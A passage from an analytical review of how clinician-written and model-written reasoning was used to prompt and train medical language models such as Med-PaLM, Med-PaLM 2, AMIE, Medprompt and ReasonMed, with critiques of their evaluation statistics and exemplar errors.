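| Shows incorrect recall of knowledge | 23.1% | 16.9% | 3.6% |
| Shows incorrect reasoning | 14.3% | 10.1% | 2.3% |
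| Contains inappropriate or incorrect content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| Helpful, according to lay raters | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |

The rise in agreement with consensus is far too large to be due to sampling chance. Flan-PaLM already had written prompts with worked examples, so most of the gain must come from the soft prompt and the choice of checkpoint.

Med-PaLM's answers gained a good deal of correct material, but their errors hardly changed. With 140 questions, a difference between two percentages near 17% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, if the ratings are treated as independent. The small falls in incorrect recall and incorrect reasoning are within that margin. The rise in inappropriate content is too, so there is little evidence that tuning made that problem better or worse.

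Singhal and colleagues suggest that tuning taught the model to write more detailed answers, which leave out less but have more room for error. Their example about whether stress causes nosebleeds fits this explanation. A physician wrote two sentences about raised blood pressure, and the researchers present this answer as one that a rater considered incomplete. Med-PaLM wrote a long paragraph that mentions blood pressure, claims that stress makes vessels in the nose break, says twice that stress affects clotting, and ends by advising people with frequent nosebleeds to see a doctor.

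An answer can also agree with consensus overall and still contain a false or unsuitable statement. Only 7.4% of Med-PaLM's answers did not meet consensus, but 18.7% had inappropriate content. At least 11.3% of the answers, or about 16 of the 140, therefore agreed with consensus but had inappropriate content. Quoting only the 92.6% that agreed with consensus leaves out inappropriate content, the measure on which Med-PaLM was furthest behind the clinicians in relative terms.

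The near tie with clinicians on consensus is also imprecise, since the difference of 0.3 points has a margin of about six points either way. Each answer received only one rating, so nobody can calculate a kappa or tell how much the scores depend on which clinician read which answer. Responses to the consensus question suggest that they do depend on it. Raters could mark that no clear consensus existed, which should depend only on the question and so be the same for all three answers. The row labels for this item are out of order in the supplement by Singhal and colleagues, but on any reading the raters chose this option for about 19% of Flan-PaLM's answers and at most 5% of the clinicians'. Either the raters differed about the state of the evidence or a poor answer made the evidence seem less settled.

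### Separate exemplars for exam questions

Separately from the forty answers, clinicians also contributed to prompts for multiple-choice exams. A panel of four, again from the US and the UK, helped the researchers choose worked examples and write chains of thought for them. The researchers used these exemplars in prompts for Flan-PaLM, without changing its parameters. They used five each for MedQA and MedMCQA, but three for PubMedQA because its research abstracts are long.

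These prompts raised accuracy on MedQA only when the model took a majority vote over eleven chains of thought. For comparison, the researchers replaced the medical exemplars with ones adapted from school math problems and took the same vote, as reported in the supplement.

| Accuracy of Flan-PaLM | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplars with answers only | 60.3% | 56.5% | 79.0% |
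| Medical reasoning, one chain | 60.3% | 53.6% | 77.2% |
| Medical reasoning, vote of eleven | 67.6% | 57.6% | 75.2% |
| Math reasoning, vote of eleven | 65.4% | 55.2% | 77.2% |

On MedQA, math exemplars accounted for 5.1 of the 7.3 points gained. Medical exemplars added the other 2.2 points, or about 28 of the 1,273 test questions, but did worse than the math exemplars on PubMedQA. Singhal and colleagues conclude that the exemplars prepare the model to solve this type of problem and don't add new knowledge. The comparison can't isolate the value of clinicians' reasoning, because the two sets differ in subject and format as well as authorship.

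Results on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, were just as uneven. A single chain of thought raised accuracy in medical genetics from 70.0% to 75.0%. In professional medicine, where questions describe patients in much the same way as MedQA, it lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 76.5%, and voting raised it only to 83.5%.

The quality of the exemplars may be part of the reason. All five MedQA explanations open with the same sentence about referring to Wikipedia for help, and some then give only one more sentence of reasoning. The explanation for the adrenal question has two: the symptoms and the mass suggest a pheochromocytoma, and phenoxybenzamine treats the high blood pressure it causes. Neither explains why labetalol would be the wrong drug to start with. In the PubMedQA prompt, one explanation begins "This is the first known report" and continues with what "we observed". It reads like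 the study's own conclusion, so it shows the model a finding when it should show how to weigh the evidence.

One exam question appears in two of the prompts with different explanations. A marathon runner has pain on the right side of his ribs, and the question asks which of four muscles would help correct a problem at ribs four and five. In the MedQA prompt, the explanation is that only the pectoralis minor originates from the third to fifth ribs. The longer explanation in the MMLU prompt is that all four muscles insert on the rib cage, but the pectoralis minor inserts at the relevant ribs. That muscle originates at the ribs and inserts on the shoulder blade, so the longer explanation has the attachments backward. Both explanations reach the correct answer, so checking the answers alone would not have caught the error.

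Errors like this may do little damage in a prompt. The preprint cites research suggesting that valid reasoning in the exemplars accounts for only a small part of the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting. Such errors could do more harm in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce the text.

### What the forty answers probably taught

Med-PaLM's medical knowledge came almost entirely from Flan-PaLM, whose parameters stayed frozen. The soft prompt could have stored a few facts from the forty exemplars, but they covered other topics and would rarely have helped with the 140 test questions. Med-PaLM also scored no higher than Flan-PaLM on MedQA exam questions (67.1% versus 67.6%). In another preliminary experiment, the researchers trained a soft prompt for exam questions, using exemplars by five clinicians, and the model scored 67.2%. If the clinicians' writing had added much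 knowledge or improved the model's reasoning, at least one of the soft prompts should have raised the score.

The exemplars more likely taught the model what a good answer to a member of the public looks like. Such an answer covers the main possibilities, sticks to accepted advice and tells people when to get help. Three sample responses in the preprint, about ear pain, night sweats and hepatitis A, follow this pattern. Each lists causes or describes the usual course of the illness, then advises readers with certain symptoms to see a doctor "for evaluation" and explains what the doctor will do. Learning this pattern would account for fewer omissions and less expected harm, even if the model gained no medical knowledge. It would not correct false information the model had already learned, which matches the nearly unchanged error rates.

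This is still an inference, because the samples don't include Flan-PaLM's answers to the same questions and so can't show which habits were new. Copying is a less likely explanation, because the researchers found no run of 25 words from Med-PaLM's 140 answers in PaLM's training data.

The design also can't show that the exemplars had to come from clinicians. A fair test would repeat the training with forty answers from another source and have the same raters compare the results. One available source was LiveQA's reference answers, which librarians collected from trusted health websites. These answers might have taught the model the same habits for much less money. Other researchers later compared expert-written and machine-written chains of thought in prompts for exam questions, but exam accuracy reveals little about the quality of advice to patients.

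Singhal and colleagues also didn't vary the number of exemplars, so we don't know whether ten would have worked as well as forty, or whether four hundred would have reduced the errors. They didn't test the effect of rationales, which would require training one version on answers with reasons and another on answers without them. They also didn't restore the questions that the clinicians had discarded to see whether the model could learn to admit uncertainty.

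The evaluation covered single written questions, with no follow-up and no patient to examine. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, James Davenport, a professor of information technology, objected that practicing medicine does not consist of answering medical questions. Maria Liakata, who works on language processing, considered the rating scheme a bigger contribution than the model. Google withheld Med-PaLM's weights for safety reasons, which kept outside researchers from running the missing comparisons on the model itself. Google's own team moved on to Med-PaLM 2, which Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models*.

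## Med-PaLM 2: what its clinician-written data did and did not do

Google announced Med-PaLM 2 in March 2023, about three months after Med-PaLM. Its best version answered 86.5% of MedQA questions correctly, up from about 67% for Med-PaLM, and physicians who compared its answers to health questions with other physicians' answers usually preferred the model's. According to the published account of Med-PaLM 2, its clinician-written training text consisted of 64 answers to questions from the public, which the training program repeated very often. This is much less than Ma and colleagues describe in their 2025 review, which cites the model as the gold standard for training on expert reasoning, in which clinicians "provide the consensus and rationale for reasoning paths".

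### Sixty-four answers, a quarter of the mixture

The team built Med-PaLM 2 on PaLM 2, a newer and stronger base model than the one behind Med-PaLM. They replaced the soft prompt with supervised fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, and took their examples from the training portions of five datasets. The preprint *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) gives the size of each dataset and its share of the mixture, which is the proportion of training examples drawn from it. The last column below is calculated from those two figures.

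| Dataset | Examples | Share of mixture | Draws per example, relative to MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 10,178 | 37.5% | 18 |
| MedMCQA | 182,822 | 37.5% | 1 |
| HealthSearchQA | 45 | 17.6% | about 1,900 |
| LiveQA | 10 | 3.9% | about 1,900 |
| MedicationQA | 9 | 3.5% | about 1,900 |

The three consumer datasets hold 64 of the 193,064 examples, or 0.03%, but they received 25% of the draws. Dividing each share by the number of examples gives the relative weight of one consumer answer and one MedMCQA question:

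$$\frac{25\% / 64}{37.5\% / 182{,}822} = \frac{0.391\%}{0.000205\%} \approx 1{,}900$$

In 100,000 draws, each consumer answer would come up about 390 times and each MedQA question about four times. Roughly four out of five MedMCQA questions would never come up.

Singhal and colleagues first weighted each dataset in proportion to its size, then gave more weight to those with more high-quality examples of varied tasks. They judged the mixture partly by accuracy on held-out multiple-choice questions. This could show whether repeating the 64 answers was hurting exam performance, but not whether giving them a quarter of the mixture, rather than a tenth, produced better advice for patients.

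The physicians' answers may have had more than a 25% weight in training, because fine-tuning scores every token of the target text. The methods section doesn't specify whether the targets for exam questions included explanations. If they contained only the answer, at about 3 tokens, while a physician's answer had about 80, the 64 answers would have made up about 90% of the terms in the loss, assuming every token counted equally. If the exam targets also had about 80 tokens because they included explanations, the share would be about 25%.

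The methods section also doesn't identify who wrote the 64 answers. This matters because LiveQA and MedicationQA came with their own reference answers, many of them not written by clinicians. Singhal and colleagues had avoided these reference answers in the Med-PaLM work. The preprint mentions elsewhere that the team used "physician-written responses" to adjust the model. A later Google paper, *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), confirms that experts wrote the answers, listing expert-written long answers to 64 questions from the same three datasets.

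These are probably all or nearly all of the exemplar answers from Med-PaLM, since there are 65 in the *Nature* version of that paper. If so, Med-PaLM 2, like its predecessor, learned from advice for the public, which did not have to include reasons.

### The claim about consensus rationales

The Med-PaLM 2 paper uses "consensus", "rationale" and "reasoning paths" for things other than text that clinicians wrote for training. Consensus is mainly a criterion for raters, who saw two answers and chose the one that "better reflects the current consensus of the scientific and clinical community". "Rationale" comes from another question on the same form, about which answer shows better reasoning. The reasoning paths are explanations that the model itself generates while answering an exam question.

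The paper describes no procedure for physicians to agree on an answer or an explanation. For the comparison with the model, physicians wrote one answer per question, which Singhal and colleagues list as a limitation because it hides the range of answers physicians might give. In the only adjudication they report, three clinicians settled disagreements about which questions to include in a small pilot study.

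Ma and colleagues also write that Google optimized Med-PaLM 2 with preference rankings from physicians, a form of reinforcement learning. In the Med-PaLM 2 paper, physicians ranked answers only to evaluate the finished model, not to train it. Another survey, *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), is closer to the paper, crediting the model's improvement to a better base model, fine-tuning on medical data and new ways of prompting.

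Med-PaLM 2's prompts included some reasoning by clinicians, because the team reused the worked examples that clinicians had helped to write for Med-PaLM. There were only a few of these examples, and they were not used as training data. Anyone deciding whether to pay clinicians for thousands of agreed rationales therefore cannot treat Med-PaLM 2's scores as evidence of what such a dataset would achieve.

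### Ensemble refinement

The model combines its own reasoning paths by a method called ensemble refinement, which extends the majority vote used in self-consistency:

1. As in self-consistency, the model receives the question after a few chain-of-thought exemplars and writes 11 varied explanations, each ending in an answer.
2. The program places all 11 explanations after the question and asks the model for a refined explanation and answer. It repeats this request 33 times, so the refined answers can differ too.
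3. The most common of the 33 refined answers becomes the final one.

If *h* is the prompt, *x* the question and $r_1, \dots, r_{11}$ the explanations from the first stage, the model draws each refined explanation and its answer $a_k$ with all of these in view, and the final answer is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{k=1}^{33} \mathbf{1}(a_k = a), \qquad a_k \sim P(a \mid h, x, r_1, \dots, r_{11}).$$

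In the earlier adrenal question, suppose six of the first 11 explanations support labetalol because it lowers blood pressure, and five support phenoxybenzamine because labetalol can make the pressure rise. A simple vote picks labetalol. A model given all 11 explanations can switch to phenoxybenzamine because the six don't address that risk, but it can also adopt a wrong answer because the explanation for it is fluent.

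The preprint compares this method with two simpler ones on nine tests, five of which appear here.

| Accuracy of Med-PaLM 2 | Five worked examples | Self-consistency | Ensemble refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 79.7% | 83.7% | 85.4% |
| MMLU anatomy | 77.8% | 80.0% | 84.4% |
| MedMCQA | 71.3% | 71.5% | 72.3% |
| PubMedQA | 79.2% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| MMLU professional medicine | 95.2% | 93.4% | 92.3% |

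On MedQA, chain-of-thought with a vote scored 4 percentage points higher than plain worked examples, or about 51 of the 1,273 questions. Refinement added another 1.7 points, or about 22 questions. Refinement was the best method on seven of the nine tests, but on PubMedQA and professional medicine the plain examples did better than either method that used explanations.

Ensemble refinement also uses more computation than self-consistency. It generates 44 outputs per question instead of 11, and in the second stage the model reads all the earlier explanations each time. Some of the extra 1.7 points may therefore come from more sampling rather than from weighing the explanations against one another. A vote over 44 ordinary samples would have separated the two effects. Because of the extra computation, the team used the method only on multiple-choice questions, not to produce the answers that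 physicians later compared.

The best MedQA score, 86.5%, came from a separate version of Med-PaLM 2 that the team fine-tuned only on MedQA, without the 64 physician-written answers. Those answers therefore did not contribute to the score most people associate with the model, though they might help explain why the main version scored slightly lower.

The gap between the versions is 1.1 points, or about 14 questions, which could easily be due to sampling chance. Faults in the test make such gaps even harder to interpret. Clinicians who re-examined MedQA for *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (Saab, Tu and colleagues, 2024) found that 7.4% of the questions lacked key information, had a wrong answer or allowed more than one reading. GPT-4-base, an unreleased general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 86.1% with five worked examples and no special medical training, so a strong base model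 could evidently reach this level without clinicians' rationales.

### The comparison with physicians

The benefit of the 64 answers was more likely to show on questions from the public. Singhal and colleagues collected 1,066 such questions, most of them from HealthSearchQA, and had physicians compare Med-PaLM 2's answers with answers by other physicians. The raters came from a pool of 15 in the US, the UK and India. They didn't know who had written which answer, and they saw the answers in random order. The physicians who wrote answers had unlimited time and could look things up. They were told to write for a layperson of average reading ability, but had no particular patient or setting in mind.

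The raters preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to the physicians' on eight of nine measures, including reasoning, omissions and likelihood of harm. For agreement with medical consensus, they chose the model's answer 72.9% of the time. The physicians did better only at avoiding inaccurate or irrelevant material. Med-PaLM was also weak here, and Med-PaLM 2 was not clearly better. When raters compared the two models directly, they said Med-PaLM 2 had more such material in 18.4% of cases and Med-PaLM in 21.5%, a difference that chance could explain.

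Med-PaLM 2's lead over the physicians may be partly due to its longer answers. On a smaller set of 140 questions, its median answer had 794 characters, compared with 565.5 for Med-PaLM and 337.5 for the physicians. Some of the measures favor longer answers, because an answer more than twice as long has more room to mention a relevant fact and is less likely to leave one out. The physicians did better on the one measure that penalizes extra material. Length is a weaker explanation for the model's lead on consensus and harm, though a fuller answer may look more authoritative. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may have helped the model, but they didn't repeat the comparison with answers of similar length.

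The model's lead also depended on raters seeing the answers side by side. When raters scored each answer to the 140 questions separately, Med-PaLM 2 and the physicians did not differ significantly on any measure after correction for multiple comparisons. One reason is the smaller sample. Another is that most answers got the top mark on most measures, which left little room for a difference.

Three physicians rated each of Med-PaLM 2's answers in this part of the study, an improvement on the single ratings for Med-PaLM. Their agreement was above 0.8 on 10 of the 12 questions on the form and above 0.6 on the other two. These figures use Randolph's kappa, which assumes that two raters guessing on a yes-or-no question would agree half the time, however rare one of the labels is. Suppose two raters report a fault in 5% of answers, each choosing the answers at random. They would agree on 0.95²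 + 0.05² = 90.5% of them, and Randolph's kappa would be

$$\frac{0.905 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.81.$$

Singhal and colleagues measured agreement among physicians with Randolph's kappa because several faults were rare, which can lower Cohen's kappa. The values were high, but they can't establish that physicians agreed about which answers were faulty. The team did not analyze how much raters varied in the side-by-side comparison.

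None of these results isolates the effect of the 64 answers. Between Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2, Google changed the base model, the training method and the rest of the training data. On 240 questions designed to provoke harmful or biased answers, raters saw a low risk of harm in 90.6% of Med-PaLM 2's answers and 79.4% of Med-PaLM's. The new base model, PaLM 2, might account for that difference by itself. Raters also considered Med-PaLM 2 less likely to cause harm than a January 2024 version of GPT-4, while scoring the two about equally on most other measures. The lower risk of harm is consistent with a benefit from physicians' text, but the models differ in too many other ways to attribute it to 64 answers.

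The team could have run a more direct test, because it already had a version of Med-PaLM 2, tuned on MedQA, that had never trained on the consumer answers. Physicians could have compared that version's answers to the 1,066 questions with those of the main version. The published results don't include this comparison, but a large difference would have suggested that the model had learned how to write for patients from the 64 consumer answers, which were repeated so often in training.

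### Twenty questions from the bedside

Consumer questions are fairly easy for a doctor, so the team added a pilot study with harder ones. Between 2017 and 2018, specialists at Stanford Medicine had sent questions about their patients' care to a consultation service, which analyzed the records of similar patients and wrote reports. The researchers started with 100 of these questions and removed those that depended on local hospital data, which left 66. Clinicians without access to Med-PaLM 2 then chose 20.

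The model answered using web search, in a procedure called chain of retrieval. It drafted an answer, split the draft into claims and wrote search queries to check them. It then summarized the studies and websites that Google returned, and wrote a new answer from only the question and the summaries. The researchers left the draft out of this last step because the model otherwise tended to stick to it. Much of the medical content in these answers therefore came from the web rather than from training.

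For each question, a specialist in the relevant field and a generalist physician also wrote answers. One other specialist and eleven other generalists then ranked all three by usefulness, without knowing the source:

- Specialist raters preferred the model's answer to the generalist's on 65% of the questions.
- Generalist raters preferred those two about equally often.
- Both groups preferred the specialist's answer to the model's about 60% of the time.

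The sample is too small to support firm conclusions. For the specialist raters, 65% means 13 questions out of 20, and a fair coin would land heads at least 13 times in 20 tosses about 13% of the time. The evidence for the specialists' lead over the model is even weaker, at about 12 questions out of 20 from the same raters. The ranking is still plausible. It differs from the result on consumer questions, where the model beat physicians on nearly every measure, but those physicians were writing short answers for laypeople, often outside any specialty they had. An expert answering a hard question in their own field is a more demanding comparison.

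### AMIE: 191 questions with experts' reasoning

A later Google system, AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), comes closer to what Ma and colleagues describe. AMIE is a version of PaLM 2 that Google tuned to interview patients by text chat and suggest diagnoses. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, Tu, Palepu and colleagues (2024) report a set of 191 MedQA training questions for which clinical experts wrote step-by-step reasoning leading to the correct answer. McDuff and colleagues trained their version of AMIE, which lists possible diagnoses for difficult cases, on a set of the same size and description.

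These texts are rationales in the full sense, and they were used in training, not just in a prompt. But they are a small part of the data. Of the 11,450 MedQA questions used to train AMIE, only 191 (1.7%) had reasoning written by experts. Tu and colleagues also used the 64 consumer answers, 65 clinician-written summaries of hospital notes, transcripts of 89,027 real medical conversations, and 11,686 simulated conversations in each later round of training. The journal version, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, describes the 191 questions in almost the same words. None of the three papers reports how many experts wrote the reasoning, whether they had to agree on it, or how much weight it received in the training mixture.

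Tu and colleagues cite the Med-PaLM 2 paper where they introduce the 191 questions, so experts may have written this reasoning for Med-PaLM 2, in which case the paper on that model left it out. However, the list of Med-PaLM 2's training data has no such entry. Saab and colleagues, who include several members of the Med-PaLM 2 team, also wrote in 2024 that MedQA "lacks expert demonstrations of the reasoning process". They blamed this lack for the reasoning errors of models trained on MedQA and gave Med-PaLM 2 as their example.

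The possible effect is small in any case. If all 191 explanations were hidden among the 10,178 MedQA examples and had the same weight as the rest, they would have made up

$$\frac{191}{10{,}178} \times 37.5\% \approx 0.7\%$$

of the draws. The model would still not have trained on a large body of experts' reasoning, and nothing suggests that a panel had reached a consensus on it.

Tu and colleagues compared AMIE with primary care physicians in 149 scenarios with actors as patients, and specialists rated AMIE higher on 28 of 32 measures. The researchers then had AMIE diagnose from the physicians' conversations instead of its own. An automated grader built on Med-PaLM 2 rated these diagnoses about as accurate as AMIE's earlier ones and more accurate than the physicians'. AMIE's advantage in diagnosis thus seems to have come from interpreting information rather than gathering it.

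The researchers didn't train a version of AMIE without the 191 explanations, so it's unclear whether these improved its interpretation, the skill that experts' step-by-step reasoning ought to teach. They also analyzed the simulated conversations and the efficiency of AMIE's questions, among other things, but not the effect of the experts' reasoning. The same gap affects the results of McDuff and colleagues, whose version included the correct diagnosis among its first ten suggestions in 59.1% of 302 difficult published cases, compared with 33.6% for physicians working without help.

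For Med-Gemini, its next family of medical models, Google had a model write the reasoning for MedQA questions instead of collecting more explanations from clinicians, which Saab and colleagues considered too slow to gather and hard to scale. They still used clinicians' answers for the consumer questions, and increased the number to 260.

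## Clinicians' rationales against machine-written ones: the Medprompt test and after

Before Google turned to machine-written reasoning for Med-Gemini, researchers at Microsoft compared it with clinicians' reasoning on exam questions. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 answered more questions correctly with reasoning it had written itself than with clinicians' reasoning. The test used only five exemplars, so it is limited evidence. Even so, several later projects had models write the rationales and asked clinicians to design the steps or check the text.

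### Five exemplars, two sets of reasoning

The comparison was a side experiment in the development of Medprompt, a method for prompting GPT-4 on exam questions. GPT-4 answered the MedQA questions using prompts with five fixed exemplars, without a vote among multiple answers. Its accuracy was 83.8% when the exemplars contained the expert-crafted reasoning from the Med-PaLM 2 prompt and 86.9% when they contained GPT-4's own reasoning.

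The 3.1-point gap is about 39 of the 1,273 questions. Treating the two runs as independent gives a margin of error of about 2.7 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were included. However, a different set of five exemplars might have changed either score.

The test also can't show whether the clinicians' reasoning helped GPT-4 at all. That would take a third run using the same five questions with their answers but no reasoning. GPT-4 scored 81.4% with five answer-only exemplars in an earlier study, but that study used the first release of the model.

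Nori and colleagues illustrate the difference with the question about the marathon runner's rib pain from the Med-PaLM prompts. The expert version gives one reason, which is that only the pectoralis minor, of the four muscles, originates from the third to fifth ribs. GPT-4's four-sentence version first names the internal intercostals, which lie between the ribs, as the main muscles of rib exhalation, and notes that they aren't among the options. It then chooses the pectoralis minor because that muscle attaches to the relevant ribs and can pull them down during exhalation when the shoulder blade is fixed.

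Although GPT-4's version is more detailed than the expert's thin but correct sentence, it gets the mechanism backward. When the shoulder blade is fixed, the pectoralis minor lifts these ribs. This helps the patient because in an exhalation dysfunction the ribs stay in the lowered position.

### Keeping only the rationales that end in the right answer

The rib explanation survived because Medprompt checks only the final answer. The full method works as follows:

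1. GPT-4 receives a training question with its options and writes an explanation, followed by an answer.
2. A program compares that answer with the answer key. If they differ, it drops the question, on the assumption that the reasoning can't be trusted.
3. For each new question, the program finds the five most similar questions in the remaining pool and places them, with their explanations, in the prompt.
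4. GPT-4 answers the new question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins.

Medprompt brought GPT-4 to 90.2% on MedQA, compared with 86.5% for the best version of Med-PaLM 2. Adding the written reasoning contributed 3.4 points, more than any other part, although each part's contribution depends on the order in which they are added. Little of the method is specific to medicine. On eight other exams, in subjects such as law, accounting and nursing, it raised accuracy by 7.3 points over a prompt without exemplars, about the same as its 7.1-point gain on the medical tests.

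How much the filter in step 2 achieves depends on how often bad reasoning ends in a right answer. Suppose a share *u* of the explanations is unsound, an unsound one reaches the right answer with probability *g*, and a sound one always does. The unsound share of those that survive is then

$$\frac{ug}{ug + (1-u)}.$$

If 20% of the explanations are unsound and each of those ends in a blind guess among four options, *g* is 0.25 and the filter cuts the unsound share to about 6%. But a model that remembers where a muscle attaches but gets its action wrong does better than guessing. If *g* is 0.6, 13% of the surviving explanations are unsound. If the model sees the correct answer before it writes, *g* is close to 1 and the filter removes almost nothing.

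Medprompt's published algorithm has GPT-4 answer without seeing the answer key, although a figure caption describes GPT-4 as working from a question and its correct answer. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that invented or incorrect reasoning can still yield the right answer. The algorithm also discards the questions that GPT-4 gets wrong, which leaves fewer of the hardest ones in the pool, much as happens when a panel of clinicians discards the questions it can't agree on.

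### Why GPT-4's own reasoning did better

Nori and colleagues observe that GPT-4's explanations were longer and had finer reasoning steps than the experts'. They suggest that such text may suit the model's strengths and limitations. They also suggest that the experts' explanations may contain hidden assumptions that don't hold for every question, while GPT-4's are more neutral.

Length is the simplest of these explanations. A model shown a one-sentence rationale tends to write one of the same length, so it does little intermediate work before answering. In a follow-up study, *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) told OpenAI's o1-preview model either to answer as fast as possible or to take its time, and accuracy tended to rise with the amount of reasoning. This gives the explanation some support, but only indirectly, because they varied the instructions rather than the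 exemplars.

The idea that GPT-4 does best with explanations in its own style is plausible but harder to judge. In the study by Wei and colleagues, math exemplars worked well regardless of who wrote them, which suggests that style matters less than including the steps. One could test the idea by having GPT-4 expand the clinicians' reasoning to the length of its own, or by giving it equally long explanations from a different model. The suggestion about hidden assumptions has the least support, since Nori and colleagues give no example of one.

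Another, simpler reason to expect the experts to lose is that their exemplars were brief, formulaic and written in 2022 for a weaker model, Flan-PaLM. Clinicians helped to write them, but they are a poor sample of what clinicians can write. The experts who annotated MedThink-Bench set out every step separately, and exemplars like theirs would have made the comparison fairer.

So the finding covers one model, one exam and one small set of expert exemplars. It is a good reason not to pay clinicians to write five short rationales for a GPT-4 prompt, but it has little bearing on fine-tuning. No one in the experiment graded the explanations themselves, and the rib example suggests that the higher-scoring set was not the more accurate one.

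### Exemplars and reasoning models

A year later, it mattered less who wrote the exemplars. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1-preview to reason at length before answering. Without exemplars, it scored 96.0% on MedQA, well above GPT-4 with the full Medprompt procedure. Adding five exemplars significantly lowered its accuracy on MedQA over three runs. On other tests, their effect was inconsistent and, on average, harmful. Taking a vote among several answers still helped on every test.

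Nori and colleagues suspect that the additional examples confused the model. Their examples contained only questions and bare answers, so the study did not repeat the comparison between clinicians' rationales and machine-written ones. It shows that a model that already reasons at length may do better without examples, but it did not test whether well-written rationales would have lowered performance less than bare answers did.

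MedQA scores are also now too close to the maximum to show much difference between good rationales and bad ones. Nori and colleagues think o1-preview may have reached the highest score possible given the test's faulty questions. Memorized test questions probably don't explain the whole result, since the model also correctly answered 98.2% of 275 questions from a Japanese licensing exam given after its training data ended.

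### ReasonMed: 370,000 explanations and no clinician

By then, machine-written rationales had found another use, as text for training smaller models. For Sun, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonMed*, the starting point was about 195,000 exam questions, 94% of them from MedMCQA. Three open models wrote three explanations each for every question, about 1.75 million in all. One of the three, Qwen2.5-72B, then graded them against the answer key. It judged whether each explanation picked out the key clinical facts, considered every option, avoided factual errors and led to the right answer. The number of failures among the nine explanations decided the next step:

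- With up to four failures, Qwen2.5-72B chose the two best explanations.
- With five to seven, GPT-4o-mini revised the two best, using the list of faults from the grading.
- With eight or nine, OpenAI's o1 wrote new ones.

This filter is stricter than Medprompt's because it checks the reasoning as well as the answer. But the grader also wrote a third of the explanations, and a model that has learned a false statement about a drug will tend to approve explanations that repeat it. GPT-4o scored samples of the finished set at 8.45 out of 10, compared with 8.03 and 8.18 for two earlier machine-written sets. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that models did all the filtering and scoring and may make systematic errors.

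They also tested how much of the text a small model needs by training Qwen2.5-7B on the full reasoning, on a short summary of it, or on both.

| Training text | MedQA | MedMCQA | All tests | Average output, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 67.5% | 60.9% | 67.0% | 225 |
| Full reasoning | 66.3% | 64.7% | 69.1% | 555 |
| Both | 66.9% | 65.1% | 69.6% | 626 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that detailed reasoning with a summary works best. But the entire gap between summaries and full reasoning comes from MedMCQA, which supplies 4,183 of the 7,545 test questions. On MedQA, which has longer patient cases, the three versions differ by no more than chance would produce. That would be strange if the full texts taught the model to reason, because MedMCQA's short questions often require little reasoning. More likely, the longer texts contain more facts, and the model learned some of them.

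### The multilingual traces: separating reasoning from facts

In *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Ferrazzi, Soroa and Agerri (2025) describe a set of more than 500,000 explanations in English, Italian and Spanish, which they call reasoning traces. For each MedQA or MedMCQA question, a program retrieved related passages from medical pages on Wikipedia. The model Qwen3-32B then received a cleaned-up version of the passages, the question, the options and the correct answer, and wrote a trace that weighs the options before reaching a conclusion.

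Ferrazzi and colleagues discarded the traces that ended in a wrong answer, less than 5% of the total. They take the low figure as a sign that the pipeline works, but the model was given the correct answer, so the figure mostly measures how well it followed instructions. In the earlier formula, *g* was close to 1.

The more informative experiment trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on four versions of the material. The last column shows the average score on nine tests, three in each language.

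| Training text | MedQA, English | MedMCQA, English | All nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 59.6% | 55.2% | 51.6% |
| Reasoning, without Wikipedia | 67.4% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| Reasoning, with Wikipedia | 69.8% | 58.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, with all three languages together | 71.6% | 59.0% | 57.6% |

Training on reasoning without the Wikipedia material raised accuracy by 7.8 points on the English MedQA questions but left it unchanged on the English MedMCQA questions. Adding the Wikipedia material then raised MedMCQA accuracy by 3.8 points. This fits the idea that worked reasoning helps with patient cases, while facts help with short factual questions regardless of who writes the facts down. Each result comes from a single training run of one model, so the individual figures deserve some caution.

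Part of the gain may also reflect a loss of accuracy from answer-only training. Before any of this training, the same Llama model averaged 53.6% with two similar worked examples in its prompt. Training on answers alone left it below that level, and training on the reasoning without Wikipedia raised it only slightly above. Rationales can therefore look more valuable when compared with answer-only training than when compared with the original model.

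Ferrazzi and colleagues also compared their traces with three earlier machine-written sets, MedReason, m1 and Huatuo. The new traces did better as training text for 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Qwen in nearly every case, though Huatuo worked better for Qwen on MedQA and MedMCQA. The earlier sets were in English, however, and two thirds of the tests were in Italian or Spanish. The best model trained on the new traces, with two traces in its prompt, beat the best Huatuo model by 7 points overall but by only 1.7 points in English.

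Used as examples in a prompt, the traces raised the accuracy of ten open models by an average of 5.8 points, and that of GPT-4o, a stronger model, by 0.5. Like the o1-preview result, this suggests that examples help a model less once it can work through the question without them.

Doctors were involved only in reviewing the output. Two of them studied 20 questions that the best trained model had answered wrongly and identified three kinds of fault: neglected details of the case, wrong medical knowledge and faulty logic. Eleven doctors then checked another 75 explanations for these faults, with one doctor per explanation. The main weakness was medical knowledge, especially how a patient's characteristics affect the disease. Developers can use a review of this size to decide what to fix, but not to estimate how many of the 500,000 traces contain such faults.

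### Step-CoT: clinicians design the steps

Clinicians had more influence on *Step-CoT*, because they decided what the reasoning should cover before a model wrote any of it. Fan, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Step-CoT*, wanted explanations of chest X-rays that follow the order in which a radiologist works. Clinical experts drew up seven multiple-choice questions:

1. Is there an abnormal light or dark area?
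2. How is it distributed?
3. What pattern does it have?
4. Where is it?
5. Does it have a clear border or other internal features?
6. Does it affect nearby structures?
7. What is the most likely diagnosis?

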